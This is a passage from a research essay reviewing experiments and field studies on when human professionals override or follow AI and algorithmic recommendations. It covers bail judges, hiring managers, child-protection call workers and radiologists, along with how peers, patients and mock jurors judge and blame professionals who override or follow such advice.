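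Almog thinks the workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. After the task, he let them choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise. Twelve percent chose confidence in their judgement over effort or skill when the feedback would not mention their reliance on the AI, compared with 26 percent when it would state whether they had used the AI more than average. But the instructions for the second group also warned that heavy reliance might concern future employers and said the chosen trait could help with this, so some of the shift may be due to those instructions.

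The workers did penalize each other for relying on the AI, as they had feared. Almog rehired some of them and had 93 score other workers' profiles, with pay that depended on a matched partner's accuracy in the next round. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. In Almog's model, a worker who expected to be scored this way would switch to the AI's answer only if she thought it at least 36 percentage points more likely to be right than her own. Some penalty might make sense, since a worker who reached 80 percent accuracy with few switches probably got more images right on her own. But workers would have the AI in the next round too, and refusing its help had just made them less accurate.

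The two experiments gave different results on who is most affected. In the online study, the effect came almost entirely from non-white participants, and Almog warned that visible reliance on AI could increase inequality. The larger field experiment found no difference by race, so the earlier pattern may have been due to chance.

### How people rate professionals who use AI

Evidence that doctors may be judged more harshly for using computer aids long predates modern AI. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients derogate physicians who use a computer-assisted diagnostic aid*, asked students to imagine being patients with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in the leg. In different versions, the doctor used no computer aid, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical centre. The students gave doctors who used an aid lower ratings for diagnostic ability and professionalism.

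In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (2013), Shaffer, Probst and colleagues included doctors who sought advice from other people, to test whether participants would think less of any doctor who needed help. According to a summary by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, participants rated doctors higher when they decided alone or consulted colleagues than when they used the computer (*Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?*, 2013), so they objected to the computer rather than to asking for help.

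Clinicians can be just as harsh toward colleagues who use AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a doctor prescribing a new drug for diabetes and rated the doctor's competence on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.99 when the story did not mention AI, 4.94 when the doctor used generative AI only to verify a decision, and 3.71 when it was the main tool for the decision. The clinicians gave these lower ratings even though they considered generative AI somewhat useful for making accurate assessments.

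Patients seem to share this attitude. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for invented family doctors. Some advertisements said the practice used AI for diagnosis and treatment, and others said it never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. Every advertisement mentioned AI, so part of the difference could come from participants favoring doctors who promised never to use it. The penalty was larger among people under 45, so it may not fade as younger patients replace older ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

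These studies mostly compare using an AI with not using one. A doctor who fears such ratings might leave the AI off, or use it without saying so. But if the hospital runs it on every scan, she can't avoid it, and overriding it becomes one of the few ways left to show that she thinks for herself.

An experiment that did compare following with overriding suggests that the penalty can fall on those who override. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor always consulted a computer program, which always recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. When the test was non-invasive, and before participants learned their diagnosis, satisfaction was about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale if the doctor ordered the test than if the doctor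 ignored the advice. After they learned the diagnosis, the difference was about 17 points if the disease was harmless and 31 if it was serious.

That looks like a positive penalty gap, at least among patients, but following the program also meant doing more for the patient. Participants were even more satisfied when the recommended test was invasive, which suggests they liked thoroughness. They might feel differently about a doctor who followed an AI's advice to send them home.

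### Regret after choosing AI over a person

People may also fear regretting their choice if it goes badly. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The story specified which of these was normal at the firm and which the employee chose. In every version, the client was disappointed with the report. Participants then rated their regret from 1 to 5.

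| | Asking the analyst is normal | Using AI is normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee used AI | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Using AI added 1.1 points of regret when asking the analyst was normal, and a little over half as much when using AI was normal. Even when AI was the norm, people did not regret asking the analyst more than using the AI. Kornowicz and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments on medicine and sport by Bogard and Shu (2022), in which people came to prefer the algorithm once it was the norm.

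Participants could also blame the analyst for bad advice, which fits the earlier finding that less of the responsibility shifts to an AI adviser than to a human one. Laziness may also play a part, since participants whose employee had used AI were more likely to say the employee chose it because it was quicker and easier. The study is about whom to ask for help, so it doesn't show how an overseer would feel after following an AI's recommendation instead of relying on her own judgement.

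### How both views can hold

The two views may apply at different times. Before anyone knows the outcome, observers question the skill of a doctor who consults a computer. After something goes wrong, they look for someone to blame, and a doctor who followed the computer's advice has an excuse. In one set of studies by Shaffer and colleagues, participants had less confidence in doctors who used a decision aid but, according to ECRI, were also less likely to blame those doctors for bad outcomes.

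Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Nurek and Kostopoulou's participants preferred the doctor who followed the advice even before they knew the diagnosis, and Almog's workers penalised reliance while looking at each other's accuracy. The observer's purpose probably matters more. Almog's raters were choosing a partner and judged ability from a record of 50 answers, whereas a jury has to decide who is at fault for one injury. Relying on AI can therefore count against an overseer when observers are judging her ability, but in her favour when they are judging whether she was careless.

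Following an AI can also reduce both credit and blame. Nurek and Kostopoulou describe an experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo in which a doctor who made the correct diagnosis by following a decision aid got less credit than one who had no aid. A doctor who made a wrong diagnosis by following the aid seemed less negligent. Following an AI should therefore appeal to people with more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a success, such as a surgeon who fears a lawsuit. A freelancer competing for a contract has little to lose and needs to stand out, so she has more reason to override the AI.

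Whether following or overriding an AI draws the larger penalty may also depend on what is normal. Froomkin and colleagues expect the law to protect doctors who follow an AI once doing so is the standard of care. In the regret study, making AI the norm reduced the extra regret but did not reverse it. A bleed detector that runs on every scan in a hospital may already be ordinary practice there, while a chatbot that a doctor chooses to consult may still look like a shortcut. So as AI spreads, the social penalty for relying on it could shrink and the penalty for overriding it could grow.

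One person may face both pressures. A radiologist could build a reputation for independence by dismissing the AI's doubtful flags when little is at stake, and still follow it when a miss might kill the patient. Her overall override rate might look normal even if blame distorted her decisions in both directions.

The two views conflict on how people will respond when an employer starts recording the AI's advice next to each decision. People would override the AI less if they mainly feared blame for contradicting it, and more if they mainly feared looking dependent on it. Almog's freelancers overrode it more, but no single wrong answer in their work could hurt anyone or end a career.

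Job security should also reduce overriding among radiologists who override to impress their employers, and increase it among those who follow the AI because they fear for their jobs. Weitzner notes that a guaranteed long-term wage would remove the motive to impress altogether.

The two penalties should also have different effects on how often overrides are correct. A stronger penalty for overriding raised the share of correct overrides in McLaughlin and Spiess's first example, but a fear of looking unskilled can lower it. In the example above with accuracies of 60, 80 and 90 percent, 69 percent of overrides would be correct if only high-skill workers made them. The share falls to 49 percent when low-skill workers also override to protect their reputations. A low share could also mean that people misjudge the algorithm, so a convincing test has to vary how much others can see and check whether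 the share rises or falls.

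## The view that discouraging overrides is often right

The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model does harm because the overseer already weighs her evidence correctly. An overseer who trusts her own judgement too much overrides the AI without good reason, and a penalty pushes her towards better decisions. Weitzner's low-skill workers, who override to look skilled, would also decide better if they were penalised more heavily for wrong overrides. If most overseers override too often, an institution that makes overriding unpleasant may be helping its patients or defendants. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether overseers do override too often comes from a bail court.

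### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override its recommendation for any reason. The 2023 working paper, whose main results match those of the published version, covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

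When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, the override is hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether the defendant would have skipped court or committed a new offence if released. The outcomes of released defendants cannot simply stand in for the missing ones, since judges may have chosen whom to release for reasons that also predict misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Among defendants with risk scores at or below a given cut-off, each judge therefore saw a similar mix, but some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer. A judge who released all of them would reveal the whole group's misconduct rate, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line of best fit to 100 percent release. For the defendants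 whom the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84 percent of the total, the line ended at 13.8 percent misconduct. Repeating this for other cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to separate accuracy from leniency. A judge who releases 90 percent of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 90 percent with the lowest risk scores. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, and she ranks defendants by risk in the same way, the misconduct rate among the people she releases will match the algorithm's. Her rate will be higher only if she releases riskier defendants than the algorithm would at the same release rate.

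For 90 percent of the judges, overrides raised misconduct, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. That is a large effect, since only 15.9 percent of released defendants committed any misconduct. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent. This is lower than the rate among the defendants the judges released, which suggests that the detained defendants were less risky on average.

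The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm. The judges most likely to belong to this group overrode it about as often as the rest and at similar risk scores. They also had similar experience and politics, though former police officers were much less likely to be among them.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in their use of private information, meaning information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs, then estimated how the judges would have done had they always decided as predicted. The two groups' predicted decisions were about equally good. The better judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, so the private information was helping them. The weaker judges' real decisions were worse than their predicted ones, which suggests that they would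 have done better to ignore it.

For example, the weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helped much in predicting misconduct. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for a defendant accused of a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges barely changed theirs. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race.

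These judges had little private information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. A radiologist who examines the scan herself has much more information, so her overrides may be better than theirs. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a bad override is unusually easy to define. Some judges may have pursued other aims anyway, but the results hardly changed when the researchers weighted offences by their social cost. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness.

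The algorithm was a simple points system. Ninety-five percent of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm that the researchers built from the same inputs.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern in 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone regardless of the rating. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a lot about how long a recruit would stay. After a firm introduced the test, new recruits stayed about a quarter longer.

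Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

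The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants who had waited stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4 percent longer than the yellow ones, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Managers also do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. In six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers.

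Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting managers' discretion could demoralise them and waste the knowledge of good managers. They add that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

### When a penalty lowers the error rate

Both studies suggest that many overseers would do better to follow more often, but a penalty for overriding also affects those who override well. The earlier example with two random numbers can be used to compare these effects. The overseer sees H, the AI sees M, and the case is bad when H and M add up to at least 1. Suppose that only some overseers see H, while the others see an unrelated random number but trust it as if it were H.

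With no penalty, both kinds of overseer override in 25 percent of cases. The informed overseer's overrides are right 75 percent of the time, and she errs in 12.5 percent of cases overall. The uninformed overseer effectively picks her overrides at random, so only 25 percent of them are right, because the AI is wrong in 25 percent of cases. She errs in 37.5 percent of cases overall, and would err in only 25 percent if she always followed the AI.

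A penalty of 2 halves each overseer's overrides. The informed overseer's error rate rises to 15.6 percent, and the uninformed overseer's falls to 31.3 percent. Because the penalty prevents twice as many errors by the uninformed overseer as it adds for the informed one, it lowers the average error rate if fewer than two thirds of overseers are informed.

| Added loss for a wrong override | Informed overseer's error rate | Uninformed overseer's error rate | Lowers average error if the informed share is below |
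| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 36.4% | 92% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 31.3% | 67% |
| Without limit | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50% |

These figures illustrate the trade-off and do not describe any real workforce. They show that a mild penalty can help even when most overseers are informed, because it changes an informed overseer's decision only in near-ties. If half of overseers are informed, a penalty of 2 gives the lowest average error rate, at 23.4 percent. If a third or fewer are informed, forbidding overrides altogether is best.

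Real overseers are seldom either fully informed or guessing, as they are in this example, so putting the bail court's 10 percent into it would not show that judges should never override. The same judge may understand addiction well and overreact to a violent crime. A court also cannot easily penalise only its worst overriders. Although the judges in the bail study decided about 600 cases each on average, Angelova and colleagues found their estimates generally too imprecise to rate individual judges.

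### Average and marginal overrides

A penalty deters the overrides that an overseer is least sure about. Its effect depends on how good those overrides are, and they can be much better or worse than the average override. In the example, the penalty of 2 makes the informed overseer give up overrides that would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for all of her overrides. The overrides that the uninformed overseer gives up would have been right 25 percent of the time, the same as for all of her overrides.

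If 60 percent of overseers are informed, 55 percent of overrides are right when there is no penalty, so overriding improves on the AI's advice on average. But only 47.5 percent of the overrides that the penalty deters would have been right, so the penalty still lowers the error rate. An institution that decided against a penalty because most overrides were right would be making a mistake.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The success rate of overrides rises with the penalty, so a hospital cannot tell from a high success rate whether its radiologists are well informed or too frightened to override unless they are almost certain.

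The bail result is also an average, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still make some good overrides, and a penalty might remove those first. In the example, the overrides an informed overseer is most sure of are her best, but a judge who has just heard about a violent crime may be both sure and wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If people are that bad at spotting the AI's errors, a penalty could leave the worst overrides in place. Pressure to follow has not clearly helped in bail courts either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for re-election followed more recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

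### Faulty scores and missing aims

An AI's track record is also a poor guide to the days when it malfunctions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a failure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them risk scores from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker who wanted to drop one needed a supervisor's approval. This requirement made overriding the tool harder whether or not the worker was right.

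A glitch then corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by recording them as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the cases in which the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. They seem to have been right to suspect the underrated cases, because more than half of the investigations in those cases led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations.

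Workers also resisted some false alarms, even though they needed approval to do so. They investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool labelled as mandatory, but 57 percent of those the glitch had labelled by mistake. They were worse at noticing that a score was too high lower down the scale.

Unlike many overseers, the workers could look up the original records, which were still correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Most of the comparisons also use the tool's correct score as the standard, so they show that people can notice a broken algorithm, which is easier than outperforming a working one. Still, under a penalty severe enough to stop nearly all overrides, workers would have followed the faulty scores in those cases.

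De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a call worker should consider more than risk. The agency's resources, a recent investigation of the same family and the details of the call also matter, so a worker can trust the score completely and still have good reason to decide against it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection setting, found that workers using an algorithm produced smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in investigations than the algorithm would have alone. The extra investigations that the algorithm alone would have led to were not associated with a greater reduction in harm for the groups affected. An audit that checked only whether overrides improved predictions would miss this benefit, and a penalty based on such an audit would punish workers for pursuing their agency's other goals.

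### Whether experts still know something the AI does not

The case for penalizing overrides grows stronger as AI improves. When an AI errs in 25 percent of cases, random overrides spoil three correct decisions for each error they fix. At an error rate of 5 percent, they spoil nineteen. An informed overseer also has fewer errors to catch.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When people were better at the task than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Recent medical trials have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

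*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to count good and bad overrides. In the study, 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions on skin disease alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87 percent of the time, even though it did not use the best model available. In cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right at first, the doctors rejected the AI's answer 92 times, and the AI was right in 61 of them.

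The doctors had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Their overrides were right in 23 of 56 cases when they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, compared with 8 of 36 when they thought at least one did. But most overrides were wrong even when the doctors saw no supporting source, so doctors can know something useful about an AI's answer without knowing enough to justify overriding it.

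Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show formally in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that an expert's opinion improves a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold at which a different action becomes best. They tested this with five radiologists and an AI model that read chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. On average, the radiologists' opinions improved the model's predictions considerably. But when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss, their opinions could improve decisions in only 7 of the 25 pairs. Even where reader and model disagreed most, the model's original decision was best about 97 percent of the time. That figure fell to 28 percent when a miss counted as five times as bad as a false alarm. A penalty on overrides would therefore do more harm in the second situation, which is closer to that of a radiologist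 looking for a brain bleed. The X-ray model is older, however, and radiologists might have less to add to a better one.

Experts may also contribute most when they do not have to choose between their own answer and the AI's. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), several teams of data scientists reported that accepting the AI's proposals uncritically made their results worse. Their reports do not come from a controlled comparison, though.

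*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study, since updated with newer models, in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone, partly because the doctors left out many of the AI's good suggestions. If the doctors had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI as they had used it, because the doctors had included things the AI missed.

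In work like this, a penalty for leaving out the AI's suggestions could improve care without discarding the doctor's knowledge, because she could still add her own ideas. But a radiologist who has to report either a bleed or no bleed can correct the AI only by overriding it, so a penalty that prevents careless overrides may also prevent some useful ones.

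## Do jurors and the public blame the person who overrode the AI more?

Courts have decided too few malpractice cases involving AI to show whether juries punish professionals more for following wrong AI advice or for overriding correct advice, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In these, ordinary people read about a fictional error or watch a fictional trial, then judge how much the professional was at fault.

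### A missed brain bleed, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein's team ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring the penalty gap and both of its parts. The three versions of a missed brain bleed described earlier came from this experiment. In it, 652 adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed, and another 682 read about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the share who sided with the patient.

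| What jurors read about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When jurors heard nothing about error rates, the penalty gap for the bleed was about 23 points, 17 from the override penalty and 6 from cover. For the cancer it was about 15 points, nearly all from the override penalty. The override penalty for the bleed was too large to attribute to chance, but cover was not clearly different from zero in either case. This pattern looks like Hospital A, which has an override penalty and no cover. However, only about 130 people read each version, so the true cover for the bleed could be zero or well over ten points.

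Bernstein thinks jurors punish overrides because they overrate AI. He told Brown University that people often think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the penalty for overriding it disappeared in the bleed case. But jurors who learned that only 1 percent of the AI's all-clears were wrong also became more forgiving of a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with it, and the protection from agreeing with the AI rose to 22 points. The gap between overriding and agreeing was therefore still about 15 points. In the cancer case it was 17 points, slightly more than when jurors weren't told the error rates.

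The groups were too small to show whether the gap changed. Still, in the bleed case, telling jurors the error rates seems to have made Hospital A similar to Hospital B, where following the AI gave cover but overriding it carried no penalty. Telling jurors how often an AI errs may therefore remove the override penalty but leave radiologists with much of their reason to follow the AI.

Both error rates are realistic. In the audit by Pettet and colleagues, 42 percent of the detector's flags were false, and 1.4 percent of the scans it passed as clear contained a bleed. The second rate is low because most scans have no bleed to miss, and the detector still missed 16 of the 112 bleeds in the audit, or one in seven. Jurors who hear that 1 percent of an AI's all-clears are wrong may conclude that any bleed it missed was almost invisible. They might excuse the radiologist less if they heard what share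 of bleeds the AI misses.

### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

An AI can also recommend a departure from usual practice, and some legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would punish doctors who follow it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as high. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less blame.

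In ratings from the 1,356 Americans in the analysis, doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard dose averaged 5.77, and those who rejected it averaged 3.87. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted it averaged 5.09 and those who rejected it averaged 4.55. Keeping to standard care against the AI's advice therefore didn't protect doctors, who were rated slightly worse than those who followed the advice.

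In these comparisons, a doctor who rejects the standard dose has both contradicted the AI and given the patient five times the usual amount. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two, as the definition of the penalty gap requires.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians stood in for the medical experts whom German judges usually appoint and whose opinions often decide a case. The table regroups the averages from both experiments by the dose the doctor gave.

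| Who judged | Dose given | Followed the AI | Overrode the AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Americans, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
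| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

(The 6.07 appears in print as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, a doctor could get only one of these increases, so accepting and rejecting its advice scored fairly close.

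By 2023, Americans rated following the AI only 0.42 points higher than overriding it. The difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71 (5.45 versus 4.74), and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. They describe this as a replication, and the pattern did repeat, but the penalty gap for a given dose was about a third of its earlier size.

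Tobia and colleagues had instead predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Perhaps Americans had seen more of AI's mistakes by 2023. But Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question slightly differently, so we cannot be sure that attitudes changed.

The German public gave the AI's advice the least weight. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated a doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. There were only 248 physicians, so the difference between their 0.24 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance, but on average they too gave lower ratings to a doctor who had overridden the AI. A legal system that relies on experts may therefore still penalise overrides.

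Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without an AI, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from extra blame for overriding the AI and how much from reduced blame for following it.

### Simpler aids and a filmed trial

Some earlier research on simpler computer aids found a different pattern. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, had 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. As at Hospital B, participants found less fault with a doctor who had followed the aid than with one who had no aid, and about as much fault with a doctor who had defied the aid as with one who had none.

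Participants were lenient even when the doctor had followed the aid against his own opinion. They blamed him less than a doctor who had erred alone, although he may have given up the right answer. The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates but accurately predicted how the undergraduates would judge, so these future doctors seemed to know which choice would protect them from blame.

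Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, came closer to a real trial. They sent a national sample of Americans a DVD of a malpractice trial over a possible appendicitis. The versions varied in whether the patient had many symptoms or few, whether the doctor's decision about operating fitted those symptoms, and whether he used a diagnostic aid. The outcome was always equally bad. Jurors sided more often with the doctor when his decision fitted the symptoms, and using an aid made no difference to the verdict. But jurors who found the doctor at fault wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied an aid than if he had heeded one.

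*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an earlier conference summary of the trial study, did report an effect on verdicts, with jurors more likely to find against a doctor who ignored an aid when it indicated appendicitis. This is weak evidence because the published abstract does not mention the effect. The result on punishment appears in both the summary and the abstract, but it comes from only the 249 of 655 jurors who found the doctor at fault.

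Jurors in the trial could judge the doctor's decision without relying on the computer. A doctor who refused to operate despite many symptoms looked wrong whether or not an aid had told him to operate. In the short stories about radiologists, Bernstein's participants could not look at the scan, so the AI's flag was one of their few clues about how visible the bleed was.

### When AI adds to the blame on the human

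In these medical experiments, people blamed a doctor who followed the computer less than, or about as much as, one who overrode it. But following an AI does not always reduce the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nobody knew which member had caused the problem. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they were asked to imagine being that human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which the researchers think is why they held the human more responsible.

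People also blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have stepped in. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found this even when the person had no time or ability to take over, as in a self-driving car crash. An overseer always has the formal power to override, so people may blame her for AI errors she had little chance of catching.

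Jurors can also blame people for handing part of their work to an AI. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors thought auditors more negligent when an AI rather than the audit staff had chosen which irregularities to follow up.

The bank and audit studies compared an AI with human colleagues, whereas cover means being blamed less for following an AI than for deciding alone. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between them. In *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, participants read about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had given input, but a human adviser's input reduced responsibility by about as much.

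The gap in blame that mock jurors show for radiologists may not exist for judges in bail courts, at least among voters. When Americans read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian, they blamed the judge about equally whether an algorithm had recommended probation or jail. They also blamed him no less than a judge who had decided alone, partly because they thought a judge who followed an algorithm should have relied more on his own judgement.

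### When an overrider deserves more blame

In the medical stories, the overrider rejected advice that turned out to be right, and the follower accepted advice that turned out to be wrong. Jurors knew how the advice had turned out, but the doctor could not have known when deciding. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* defines a hindsight effect as believing that the reported outcome was more likely than it really was. A flag in the record makes this mistake more likely because it makes the bleed look like something anyone should have expected. In Nurek and Kostopoulou's experiment, participants already preferred the doctor who followed the program, and their preference grew once they learned that the disease was serious. Hindsight may explain the increase, but not the initial preference.

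The AI's result is also evidence of how carefully the radiologist read the scan, even if she never saw that result. Suppose careful and hurried readings are equally common, and 80 percent of bleeds are plain and 20 percent are faint. A careful reading misses 1 percent of the plain bleeds and a hurried one misses 10 percent, while both miss half of the faint ones. The AI flags 95 percent of the plain bleeds and 40 percent of the faint ones. The table shows what a juror should conclude from these numbers about a radiologist who missed a bleed.

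| What the juror knows | Chance that the reading was hurried |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist missed a bleed | 62.5% |
| The AI flagged the same bleed | 71% |
| The AI missed it too | 51% |

If the AI found the bleed, the bleed was probably obvious, and a careful radiologist seldom misses an obvious one. A fair juror would therefore think worse of the radiologist who missed it, even though she did not override the AI.

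But if the AI's success counts against the radiologist, the same reasoning implies that its failure should give her cover, and the two effects must cancel out on average across all the bleeds that radiologists miss. In Bernstein's results where jurors were not given error rates, the override penalty was much larger than cover. The two would cancel out only if jurors believed that the AI catches about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists miss, and about one in nine of the cancers. People who think of AI as magic presumably expect it to catch more than that. The calculation is rough, because the share of jurors who side with a patient differs from one juror's degree of belief, and the estimates of cover are imprecise. Still, it suggests that jurors were reacting to something besides how visible the bleed was.

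Jurors may have seen the flag as a warning. In Pettet and colleagues' audit, about 9 percent of all scans showed a bleed, but 58 percent of flagged scans did. Under the earlier 10 percent threshold for reporting a bleed, a radiologist should clear a flagged scan only if her own examination lowers the chance of a bleed to 10 percent or less. Recognising a calcified spot might lower it that far, but a glance at the scan would not. Missing a bleed after such a warning is worse than missing one without it, which justifies blaming her more for overriding the AI without blaming her less for following it.

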